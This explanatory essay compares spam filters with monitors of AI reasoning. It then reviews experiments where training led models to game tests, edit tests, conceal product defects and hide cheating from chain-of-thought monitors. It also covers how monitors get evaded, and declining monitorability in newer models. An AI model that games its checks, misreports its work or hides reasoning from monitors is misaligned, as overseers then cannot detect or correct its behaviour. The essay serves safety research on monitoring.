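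Comparing a technique's share of spam before and after developers wrote a rule to detect it doesn't show whether the rule had an effect. If developers write rules mainly for techniques that are already common, they will often write one when a technique is near its peak, and its share would then tend to fall even without the rule. A better test would compare the technique with others that were equally common and growing at the same rate but had no rule. None of these archive studies made that comparison.

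The traps are also a biased sample. An address that never replies or buys anything may receive different spam than an active customer's address does, and Wang and colleagues warn that spammers may forge sender addresses at the trap's own domain. The archive contains few messages from its early years. It also can't show which messages spammers sent to probe a large provider's filters, which would be the most direct evidence of adaptation.

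### Tracking turnover in monitored models

Developers could apply Guerra and colleagues' method to reasoning monitors by keeping old monitors and transcripts and running every monitor on every set of transcripts. If an old monitor missed more misbehaviour in new transcripts than in old ones, developers would know that the text or the kinds of misbehaviour had changed. As with spam, finding the cause would take more work.

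The spam record suggests measuring a monitor's recall separately for each kind of misbehaviour, because high recall on familiar kinds can hide a failure on new ones. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of familiar misbehaviour, which makes up nine tenths of all cases, but only 20% of a new kind that makes up the rest. Its overall recall is still 87.5%. If developers also wait until a new kind is common before they respond, as SpamAssassin's developers may have done, the monitor could miss a rare but serious kind for a long time.

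AI reasoning will probably change more suddenly than spam did. Thousands of spammers adopted new techniques at different speeds, so old and new spam circulated together for years. Copies of one model share the same training and probably write in many of the same ways, so a new way of writing could appear everywhere on the day a developer replaces the model. Checking a monitor before each new model is deployed should therefore matter more than checking it every month.

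Unlike spam researchers, developers can also find the cause by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding only one for passing the monitor, and comparing what the two write.

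## What worked against spam outside the message text

A spammer can easily reword a message, but a computer still has to send it, and anyone who buys the advertised product still has to pay through a bank. Much of the defence against spam therefore relied on signals that spammers can't fake without spending time or money.

### Sender reputation and blocklists

A server receiving an email sees the numeric internet address of the computer delivering it. The sender can write anything in the message, including a false "From" line, but can't easily fake this address, because the server's replies have to reach it. Email providers can therefore give each address a reputation based on the mail it has sent. Providers can share this information through blocklists, so a server can look up an address and refuse the connection without reading the message.

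Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, studied spam at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. In the weeks before McColo, a major spam host, went offline in November 2008, the provider rejected between 32% and 56% of each day's spam before it reached the content filter. It did so, for example, because the sender was on a blocklist or used software that did not follow the email protocol closely enough. The content filter might have caught much of this spam anyway, so these checks may have added less to the total caught than the percentages suggest.

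Blocklists also worked quickly. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) studied Storm, a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control (a botnet). Of 40,864 Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one large blocklist. About three quarters of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the others appeared within an hour and a half. Most email domains accepted less spam from a computer after it was listed, though part of that drop may have come from filters that had learned to recognise the messages.

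### Blocking port 25

Mail servers accept mail from each other through a numbered channel called port 25. Home users rarely need it because they send mail through their provider's server, but a hijacked home computer can use it to deliver spam directly. Many internet providers therefore block outgoing connections to port 25 from home computers. The block works without judging whether a message is spam, so spammers can't evade it by rewording the message.

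Storm's software shows that the block works on individual computers. Each newly infected computer checked whether it could reach a large webmail provider through port 25. If it couldn't, it sent no spam, although the operators could still use it for other attacks, such as flooding a website with traffic. The block probably prevented less spam overall than this suggests, because the operators could infect other computers whose connections were open.

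### Proving which domain sent a message

A provider can also track the reputation of a domain, such as a bank's, but only if it knows that the domain really sent the message. Three systems check this:

- **SPF** lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a digital signature, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain publishes.
- **DMARC** checks that a domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. The owner can ask receivers to deliver mail that fails, quarantine it or reject it.

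The checks can fail on legitimate mail. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) notes that SPF causes problems for mailing lists, because a server that redirects a message may not be on the original sender's list of authorized servers.

In 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Kumaran (2023) announced Gmail's requirements in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. The rules applied to anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users. These senders also had to offer one-click unsubscribing and keep the share of their mail that users reported as spam below a limit.

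Dark Reading's *Time to Get Strict With DMARC* reports that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after Google and Yahoo began requiring DMARC records, or 265 billion fewer during most of 2024. The number of domains with a valid DMARC record rose by 60% in two months. But the share of those domains with a policy to quarantine or reject failing mail fell from 18% to under 14% in a year. Google and Yahoo did not require such a policy, and many companies feared that it would block their own mail.

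More recent figures show the same reluctance. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found DMARC records on 458,467 of the million most popular domains in July 2026. Only 46.9% of those domains asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail, slightly less than a month earlier. Popular domains are probably better managed than the wider group behind the 2024 figures, so the difference between the two percentages is not evidence of a rise. Gmail began to step up its rejections of non-compliant mail in November 2025, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

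Unauthenticated mail can fall without spam falling, because the number drops whenever a sender sets up authentication, whether that sender is a legitimate company or a spammer. A spammer can buy a domain for less than a dollar and authenticate every message sent from it. Authentication does make it harder to exploit someone else's reputation, and a spammer who uses a new domain starts without one.

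### Borrowed reputations

Spammers responded by sending mail from computers and accounts that had a good reputation or none. Kanich and colleagues say that blocklists drove the creation of large botnets, because spammers needed a constant supply of computers that were not yet listed. Spammers also sent mail through webmail accounts and hijacked blocks of internet addresses. A message from a hijacked account passes authentication because it comes from the provider's servers.

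Spammers also borrowed the reputations of websites. In 2011, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues reported in *Click Trajectories* that 32% of the spam links they followed redirected to another address. About 40% of those redirects appeared to use hacked websites. A reputation that is hard to forge can still be easy to steal, so its value as a signal depends on how well its owner protects it.

### How much money spam made

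To find out how many people buy from spam, Kanich and colleagues secretly joined Storm's control network and changed the links in some of the spam it was already sending. The new links led to a copy of the advertised pharmacy site. The copy recorded visits but took no payment details.

Over 26 days, about 350 million spam emails produced 28 attempted purchases, which would have brought in $2,731.88. Filters were one reason there were so few purchases. In the researchers' test accounts, only about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox.

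A spammer's profit per message is

$$\text{profit} = d\,r\,m - c$$

where $d$ is the share of messages that reach an inbox, $r$ is the share of those that lead to a sale, $m$ is the spammer's income from a sale, and $c$ is the cost of sending one message. Spammers who advertised for an online pharmacy typically kept about half of each sale, so the income in this campaign was about $3.90 per million messages.

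Suppose a spammer spends $3 to send a million messages and earns $3.90, a profit of 90 cents. If the cost rises by one dollar, the spammer loses money. The same happens if a better filter stops a quarter of the spam now reaching inboxes, because income falls to $2.93. A business that earned $100 from the same million messages would still be profitable after either change. When the margin is thin, defenders can make spam unprofitable without stopping most of it, and small improvements to filters, blocklists and authentication add up.

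The evidence for thin margins is mixed. Commercial spam senders charged a little under $80 per million messages, about 20 times what this campaign earned per million, so hiring them for it would have lost money. Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues think its operators were probably selling the drugs themselves, in which case their main expense may have been the work of two or three good programmers.

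Kanich and colleagues also estimate that the campaign could have earned about $1.75 million a year across the whole botnet, after the pharmacy took its half. Three programmers at $200,000 each would cost much less, so Storm's operators may have had a comfortable margin. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other campaigns. The argument that spammers had thin margins is strongest for those who had to pay others to send their mail.

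Spammers who control a botnet can also respond to a better filter by sending more messages, since each extra message costs them almost nothing. Kanich and colleagues believe that content filters led spammers to do this. Blocklists and port blocking limit this response by reducing how many messages each hijacked computer can deliver.

### The banks behind the sales

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, visited the sites and made more than 100 purchases to see who handled the money. Their findings on three kinds of service were:

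| Service | Largest provider's share of spam-advertised sites | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Almost 40% | Under $1 per domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% | From about $30 a month |
| Payment processing by a bank | Over 60% | Days or weeks, with set-up fees and background checks |

Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, which were mainly drugs, fake luxury items and pirated software. Over the next four months, many sellers kept the same bank and many others changed. Most of the sellers that Levchenko and colleagues name as having changed moved to another bank already on the researchers' list, but three drug sellers moved to the only new bank that appeared.

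Levchenko and colleagues proposed, but did not test, having American card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks. Investigators could identify a seller's new bank with a few test purchases, probably faster than the seller could open another account. In *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. A payment block would also do little against scams that steal passwords and don't need a merchant account.

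### McColo and later takedowns

The best-known takedown came on 11 November 2008, when two companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm, from the internet. Criminals had used McColo's servers to control six major botnets, whose hijacked computers then stopped receiving commands. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of that year's spam, reports a 70% drop in volume.

By January, spam had risen 156% from its low point, to about 77% of the old level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports a full recovery by the second half of March. If the volume grew back steadily over those four months, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam.

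Later takedowns achieved less. According to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), spam recovered in under a month after the loss of another host, 3FN, and in two days after the loss of a third, Real Host. Security teams then targeted the botnets themselves. Spam fell by 12% between the last quarter of 2009 and the first quarter of 2010 but remained 6% higher than a year earlier. Google concluded that spammers bought, rented or set up another botnet.

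A takedown costs spammers a lot of money once, but they can then return to their old margins. Blocklists cost them money every day because they must keep replacing listed computers. The rapid recoveries after takedowns are therefore weak evidence against the thin-margin argument, though they show that hosting was easy to replace.

The McColo shutdown also made blocklists look less effective, because it removed much of the spam they were good at catching. Clayton found that the amount of spam caught by blocklists fell by proportionally more than total spam did. A monitor's recall could fall for the same reason after developers fix the most obvious kinds of misbehaviour, even if the monitor and the remaining misbehaviour stay the same.

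### Equivalents for an AI agent

An AI agent's chain of thought resembles the text of a spam message, since the agent writes all of it. Developers can also look at what the agent does, and limit what it can do. The comparison below is an inference from the spam record:

| Evidence or control | Nearest equivalent in spam | Can the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Delivering the message | Yes, but it can't cause harm without some action that causes it |
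| Tool logs | The receiving server's record of who connected | Only if it can write to the logs or to the software that makes them |
| Permissions | The block on port 25 | Only if it can grant itself access or use somebody else's |
| Resulting state of the environment | The completed sale | Yes, and its task usually requires it to |

Actions are harder to disguise than words because they still have to produce the result the agent wants. An agent that wants to delete a file can describe the deletion as routine maintenance, but it still has to delete the file. It may have several ways to do that, some less conspicuous than others, so a monitor that looks only for familiar commands could miss the deletion.

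Tool logs are most useful if separate software writes them and the agent can't edit them. An agent's own summary of its work is only more text from the agent. Logs also need to show who acted. If an agent uses an employee's account, its actions look like the employee's, much as spam from a hijacked account looks like the owner's mail. Giving each agent its own credentials would link actions to the agent that took them, as email authentication links a message to the domain that sent it.

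Limiting permissions works even when nobody detects the misbehaviour. But Storm's blocked computers could still take part in other attacks, and an agent without access to email may still be able to send data out through a web form. Each restriction also prevents some legitimate work, which is why many companies never moved to a strict DMARC policy.

The state of the environment is hard to fake only if the check is thorough. An agent can easily write "the bug is fixed" when it isn't, and if it can edit the tests, it can make them pass without fixing anything. Passing tests that it can't see or change usually requires a real repair. Even a thorough check can miss harm that leaves no trace in the final state, such as copying private data, which would show up only in logs of what left the system.

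## Experiments on reasoning monitors under training pressure

Training can act as a monitor's adversary even if nobody wants to deceive it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task. The update then makes attempts with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. If attempt $i$ of $n$ earns reward $R_i$, the strength and direction of the push depend on its advantage:

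$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j$$

Suppose a coding task pays 1 if the code passes its tests and a monitor doesn't flag the chain of thought, and 0 otherwise. Here are eight invented attempts at an easy task and eight at a hard one:

| Kind of attempt | Reward | Easy task: attempts | Easy task: advantage | Hard task: attempts | Hard task: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes the tests | 1 | 3 | +0.5 | 0 | – |
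| Honest, fails the tests | 0 | 0 | – | 2 | −0.125 |
| Cheats, flagged | 0 | 4 | −0.5 | 5 | −0.125 |
| Cheats, not flagged | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.875 |

On the easy task, the update reinforces honest work and undetected cheating equally, but on the hard task it reinforces only undetected cheating. Each attempt works like a spammer's query to a filter, except that the feedback changes the model automatically, even if the model has no information that the monitor exists.

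### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published the first experiments on reasoning monitors under training pressure in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They began by monitoring what was then OpenAI's most advanced model during its training. The model had to add features to existing code so that a set of tests would pass, and it found two ways to avoid the tests, both of which worked on nearly every task. Both left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could later search for it and check what the monitors had caught.

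Both monitors were copies of GPT-4o, a weaker model, working from written instructions. One read the whole run, including the chain of thought, and the other read only the actions and final output:

| | With the chain of thought | Actions and output only |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the first cheat | 93% | 40% |
| Recall on the second cheat | 97% | 80% |
| Recall on both | 95% | 60% |
| Share of flagged runs that contained either cheat | 77% | 81% |

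Actions were harder to interpret here than words, though they may be harder to disguise. A strange line of code could be a mistake, but the chain of thought often contained an explicit plan to cheat.

The comparison makes the first monitor look slightly better than it is, because that monitor also raised more of other kinds of flags. Based on the figures, for every 100 runs with one of the two cheats, the monitor that read the reasoning raised about 28 other flags and the one that didn't raised about 14. Some of those flags were correct, since both monitors were looking for any kind of cheating. Baker and colleagues do not report a false positive rate, so the two monitors can't be compared at the same rate.

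### Rewarding a model for passing its monitor

Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced model on similar tasks and let it edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. The model cheated more and more as training went on, but it did so openly in its chain of thought. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only this reasoning caught nearly every case.

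When they changed the reward to also require passing this monitor, the model cheated less and produced more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to almost zero because the chain of thought no longer revealed its intention to cheat.

Early in training, the model with the monitor in its reward found more genuine solutions than the model trained without it, and did not cheat more. A developer who could measure cheating directly could stop training before obfuscation began. Baker and colleagues could measure it because they had designed their tasks to make that possible, but developers often won't be able to.

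The researchers also used the monitor the way an email provider uses a spam filter, to block bad items without changing the sender. If the monitor flagged an attempt, the model tried again, for up to 32 attempts. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of tasks on which the first accepted solution was a cheat began to rise quickly for the model trained against the monitor, but it stayed low for the model not trained against it. By the middle of training, however, the model not trained against the monitor cheated so often that it frequently produced no solution the monitor accepted in 32 attempts.

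Repeated attempts also select for cheats that the monitor misses. Suppose a model cheats on 90% of attempts, and its monitor catches 95% of cheats and flags no honest attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, the monitor accepts all 100 honest ones and 45 of the 900 cheats, so 31% of accepted solutions are cheats. Blocking avoids training the model to evade the monitor, but it works best when the model seldom cheats.

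The collapse in recall is probably close to a worst case, because the monitor couldn't see the model's actions and the cheat was simple enough for the model to carry out without written reasoning. Baker and colleagues think complex cheats would be harder to hide, though they expect more capable models to need less written reasoning.

### Accidental grading at AI companies

Training pressure can also reach a chain of thought by mistake, as in a Google training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Measurements from the run appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any released model.

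Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often words related to cheating appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention cheating rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs of cheating are proportional to the number of cheats, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end. Cheats the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted only the cheats it mentioned would have seen a small improvement, even though total cheating rose by about a quarter.

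In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model kept using words related to cheating at about the same rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although other differences between the two small runs could explain it. The effect was much milder than in Baker and colleagues' experiment, since the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its cheats.

OpenAI made a similar mistake with several models that it released, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, when it accidentally graded their chains of thought during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, saw an early draft of OpenAI's report. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that OpenAI changed the draft to address the most important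 criticisms.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error had affected two earlier models, and Anthropic took a long time to notice it.

The pressure that exposure puts on a model depends on what the grader scores. A grader that can see the reasoning but bases its score almost entirely on the answer exerts little pressure, while one that looks for suspicious plans exerts a lot. This may be why Google measured a clear effect and OpenAI did not, though the companies also used different models and measurements.

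### When rewards agree or conflict

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) studied when developers can safely reward a chain of thought. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, explain that this work separates cases where the rewards for reasoning and for the outcome are aligned, orthogonal (unrelated) or in conflict. When the rewards conflict, a model can keep behaving badly but stop mentioning it in its reasoning.

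In Baker and colleagues' second experiment, the incentives conflicted. Cheating was an easy way to pass the tests, but the model lost the reward when it wrote the reasoning that naturally goes with cheating. By contrast, a reward for checking each step of a calculation would probably be aligned with a reward for the right answer, because checking helps to find it. A rule about how to number the steps might be unrelated to the answer.

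The invented attempts in the first table suggest that two rewards can agree on an easy task but conflict on a hard one. Developers may therefore see little obfuscation on average even as it grows on the hardest tasks.

Zhou and Tao also cite MacDermott and colleagues (2025), who found that adversarial training incentives made models harder to monitor even when the models were equally accurate. Changes in task ability therefore do not fully explain the obfuscation in those experiments.

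A routine training setting may affect whether a model's reasoning matches its output. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of UK AISI, compared two runs in which models learned to cheat despite instructions not to. One run used a KL penalty, a common term in the reward that discourages a model from drifting far from how it wrote before training. The model's reasoning stopped matching its output in that run but not in the other. The penalty may have preserved the original, innocent reasoning while the task reward changed the output, but two runs are too few to establish this.

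### Obfuscation when nobody grades the reasoning

Training can lead to obfuscated reasoning even when a developer keeps the monitor out of the reward and grades only outputs. Korbak and colleagues warned that habits from graded answers can carry over to the reasoning, and Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite Drori and colleagues (2025) for this spillover. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that obfuscation learned this way can spread to tasks outside the training.

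Yan and Hewitt studied a different case, in which the reward is wrong. They used three tasks: writing a response within a word limit, scoring two equally good answers, and solving programming problems. For each task, they trained one model with a reward that matched the instructions and another with a reward that contradicted them. The contradictory rewards favored exceeding the word limit, preferring answers by Google's Gemini to answers by Anthropic's Claude, and passing only some of the tests. None of the rewards depended on the chain of thought.

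At the end of training, the models given the wrong rewards cheated 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating, because the reasoning mostly discussed only the task as stated or shrank to a few uninformative words.

A more capable monitor raised two combined measures of detection by only 0.09 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the scoring task, it caught no more cheating than the weaker monitor, because the bias towards Gemini rarely appeared in the reasoning.

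When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the instructions, two of the three models became even harder to monitor, so the contradiction between the instructions and the reward wasn't the whole explanation. Their wrong rewards favoured bad behaviour on every task in the training set, whereas flaws in the reward probably affect only some tasks in ordinary training. The 18% figure is therefore not a good estimate for released models.

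### Why a low reading proves little

The share of runs that a monitor flags depends on how often the model cheats as well as on how well the monitor works. If $c$ is the share of runs that involve cheating, $r$ is the monitor's recall and $q$ is its false positive rate, the share it flags is

$$f = c\,r + (1-c)\,q$$

If a model cheats in half of its runs, a monitor with 95% recall and a 3% false positive rate flags 49% of all runs. Suppose that after more training the monitor flags only 3%. The model may have stopped cheating, or the monitor's recall may have fallen to 3%, in which case it would flag 3% of runs however often the model cheats.

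Zhou and Tao found this ambiguity in practice. They trained a small language model on programming problems with one visible test and two hidden ones. The reward depended on the visible test, and they counted a solution as cheating if it passed that test but failed a hidden one. Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because the most common cheat let it settle immediately. A score that suggested cheating lowered the reward.

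They trained three models against each of these monitors, changing only the random seed. All six models ended with a median suspicion score of zero. Three of them cheated on 9% to 16% of attempts. The other three cheated on 88% to 94%, having learned to keep their scores low without giving up cheating. For one monitor, the model that cheated most had the lowest average score.

A third monitor read the model's internal activations. It had passed the same preliminary test as the other two, but during training the software took its score at a different point in the text, where the score was almost zero from the first step. Because of this set-up fault, the monitor exerted almost no pressure, and all three models trained with it cheated on at least 95% of attempts. Someone who looked only at the low score might have thought the training had succeeded.

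Only the hidden tests distinguished the two groups. A developer who uses a monitor in the reward therefore needs another check on behaviour that plays no part in the reward.

### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Training can also make a chain of thought more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, approach this through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought, $O$ the output and $Y$ the property a monitor looks for, such as cheating. They prove a limit on $\delta$, the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the chain of thought as well as the prompt:

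$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;Y \mid X)}$$

If the reasoning carries only 0.02 nats (natural-log units) of information about cheating, even an ideal monitor gains at most 20 percentage points from reading it.

Developers often don't know in advance which kind of misbehaviour to look for, so Anwar and colleagues propose increasing the information that the reasoning carries about the whole output. That total has two parts:

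$$\underbrace{I(Z;O \mid X)}_{\text{whole output}} = \underbrace{I(Z;Y \mid X)}_{\text{property of interest}} + \underbrace{I(Z;O \mid X,Y)}_{\text{other details}}$$

The second part covers details other than the property of interest, such as which variable names the code will use. Reasoning can reveal these details without revealing whether the code cheats, so a useful monitor needs information about the output, but that information alone is not enough.

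Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) turned this into a repair method in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. The model makes $n$ attempts at each prompt. For each attempt, the method compares how likely the output is after its own chain of thought with how likely it is on average after all $n$ of them:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{i,i}}{(p_{i,1} + \dots + p_{i,n})/n}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of output $i$ after chain of thought $k$, and $L_i$ is the output's length. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.4 after its own chain of thought and 0.04 after each of three others. The average is 0.13, so the logarithm is $\log(0.4/0.13)$, or about 1.12. If the output were equally likely after all four, the logarithm would be zero, so generic reasoning that could precede any output gets no reward.

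The method concentrates on the least informative chains of thought by capping the reward for the others. It also limits how far the model can change which output follows a given chain of thought. Without that limit, a model could earn the reward by giving ordinary phrases new meanings that no monitor would recognize. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no verdicts to learn from.

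The researchers tried this on three models that other training had made harder to monitor. One had learned to evade a monitor on coding tasks. Another was a customer-support model that concealed product defects. It had learned to disguise its reasoning from documents describing a monitor and the threat of a shutdown, without any reward for doing so. These are the results for those two, where the last column multiplies the misbehaviour rate by the share the monitor missed:

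| Model | Runs with misbehaviour | Monitor's recall | Runs with undetected misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before repair | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Coding, repaired without the limit | 10.7% | 54.5% | 5% |
| Coding, repaired with the limit | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Customer support, before repair | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Customer support, repaired without the limit | 0% | – | 0% |
| Customer support, repaired with the limit | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

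On the coding tasks, leaving out the limit raised the false positive rate from 2.9% to 20.1%, although it looks better in this table. With the limit, the rate was 3.9%, and the model genuinely solved 49% of the problems instead of 21%.

These figures also show that a developer who judges a repair by the number of flags can wrongly conclude that it made the model worse. Before this repair, the monitor would have flagged about 1.6% of all coding runs. Afterwards, with the limit, it would have flagged about 13%, although the model cheated less than a third as often.

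The third model had learned to shorten its reasoning, which lowered its score for how complete and readable that reasoning was. The repair recovered 56% of the loss on one set of science questions, 42% on a broader set and 24% on competition mathematics, while keeping most of the reduction in length. Anwar and colleagues say the method recovered "most or all of the lost monitorability" across the three models. That description fits the customer-support results, but on coding tasks the monitor still missed over 60% of cheats in the version with the limit.

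The repair also changed what the models did. On the coding tasks, it worked mainly by making the model choose reasoning that already led to correct code, and only partly by making the remaining cheats easier to see. This is welcome, but developers can't count on it, because researchers had deliberately induced the problems in all three models, and nobody has yet shown that the gains survive later training against a monitor. Encouragingly, Anwar and colleagues reported earlier that a similar reward prevented obfuscation when they applied it during such training.

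Yan and Hewitt tried to make bad behaviour more visible, though not necessarily less frequent. After a first training run, another language model compared outputs with their rewards and described what the reward seemed to favour. The researchers then repeated the training with this description in half of the prompts, so that the model would learn to mention the goal in its reasoning. The monitor's recall rose from 18% to 85%, while the rate of cheating fell only from 87% to 79%. The monitor also flagged more innocent runs, especially on the scoring task. The method seems most useful for finding faulty rewards so that developers can correct them.

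### Which results resemble good words

Zhou and Tao's result is the closest match to adding good words to spam. The reasoning changed enough to lower the suspicion score while the cheat in the output stayed the same, much as a spammer surrounds a sales pitch with harmless text. Google's accident is more like the other method Graham described in 2003, using fewer bad words.

A model can stop mentioning a simple cheat without losing anything, because the cheat is in the output, whereas a spammer who drops the bad words also drops part of the sales pitch that the reader has to see. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the model trained against the monitor even solved more tasks than the one that cheated openly. This fits the earlier forecast that monitors will degrade first on misbehaviour that needs little thought. But these experiments mostly involved simple cheats, so they don't show whether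 complex ones are harder to hide.

As with spam filters, preliminary tests poorly predicted how monitors performed under attack. Zhou and Tao's three monitors had similar scores before training began, but cheating rates afterwards ranged from 9% to 97%. Three runs per monitor are too few to tell which one was best.

Obfuscation that spreads from graded outputs has no real counterpart in spam. Spammers disguise their messages because filters block them, but a model can learn to obfuscate even when no monitor is used in its training. Under Dalvi and colleagues' distinction, this is drift, even though it looks like evasion.

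Email providers also could not make spammers write more revealing messages. The closest they came was requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail, which identified the sender's domain but did not affect the text. An AI developer can train the model that writes the reasoning as well as the monitor that reads it, and in the coding experiment this also made the model more honest.

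## How monitorability has changed across successive AI models

A model can become harder to monitor even if nobody trains it to pass a monitor. In July 2025, Korbak and 40 colleagues from AI companies, universities, nonprofits and the British government called monitorability fragile and asked developers to measure it in each new model. Developers and UK AISI have since measured it in several generations of models, and the results have worsened.

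### Why models reason in writing

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a plan might appear in a model's chain of thought. The model may need to write the plan down to carry it out, or it may just tend to think in writing. The tendency protects monitoring only weakly, because a model could lose it without becoming less capable, while a model that needs to write its plan down would fail at the task if it stopped.

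The need comes from how transformers work. A transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, and information only moves up the stack. To use a result from the top layer in the bottom layer, the model has to write it out as a token and read it back. If the stack has $L$ layers, a calculation with $S$ steps that must happen one after another takes at least

$$n \approx \frac{S}{L}$$

tokens. With 100 layers, a calculation of 1,000 steps takes at least ten. This is a simplified version of the argument, and real models write far more than the minimum, partly because one token holds little information. A step here is also the work of a single layer, which is much smaller than a step of human reasoning.

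Under the formula, a new model might need to write less if it has more layers, uses each layer several times per token, or learns to solve the same problem in fewer consecutive steps. Korbak and colleagues expected fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models got better at reasoning internally.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's researchers use Guan and colleagues' definition of monitorability, which is close to UK AISI's. The direct way to measure it is to take runs in which the model is known to have misbehaved and find the share that a monitor flags, called its recall. OpenAI did this with three monitors for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests on its newest model at the time. One monitor read only the chain of thought, another only the actions and outputs, and the third everything.

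Suppose the first monitor catches 60 of 100 bad runs and the second catches 70. If the third catches every run caught by either of the others, it catches between 70 and 100, depending on how much they overlap. A drop in the number the first monitor catches therefore matters less if the same runs can be detected from the agent's actions.

Direct tests of monitorability need examples of misbehaviour, and a well-behaved model produces few. Researchers have to set up situations that provoke misbehaviour, and the results may not apply elsewhere, so they have also used two proxies. One is no-reasoning capability, which is how hard a problem the model can solve without writing out any reasoning. The other is controllability, which is how well the model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should contain.

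No-reasoning capability indicates which tasks a model still needs written reasoning to do, and controllability indicates whether it could keep something out of that reasoning. Both measure what a model can do, so a high score doesn't show that the model would choose to hide anything.

### Controllability from March to September 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring results. It used more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a question from an existing test of science, general knowledge, tool use or programming with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain keywords or write only in lowercase.

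None of the 13 models tested followed the instruction more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest rate was 0.1%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised these rates only slightly.

Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in one small open model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. If that result had applied generally, more training would have made models easier to monitor. OpenAI said it did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low, and began publishing the scores for new models as an early warning.

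The warning came within six months. These are the scores in the Astra system card for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Comparing chains of similar length matters because short chains are easier to control. Astra tends to write shorter chains than earlier models, so the table may understate how much more control it has in practice.

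### The dispute over Astra

Shortly before Astra's release in September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique, called recurrent depth, passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes the next token. If a model goes through its layers $k$ times for each token, the minimum number of tokens in the earlier formula falls to about $S/(kL)$. Four passes would cut the minimum for the 1,000-step calculation from ten tokens to three.

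Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that some safety researchers saw Astra as a dangerous step towards models whose reasoning nobody can read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki was one of the 41 researchers who had asked developers to measure and report monitorability. In the European Union, a code of practice now calls for developers to make such reports to the AI Office.

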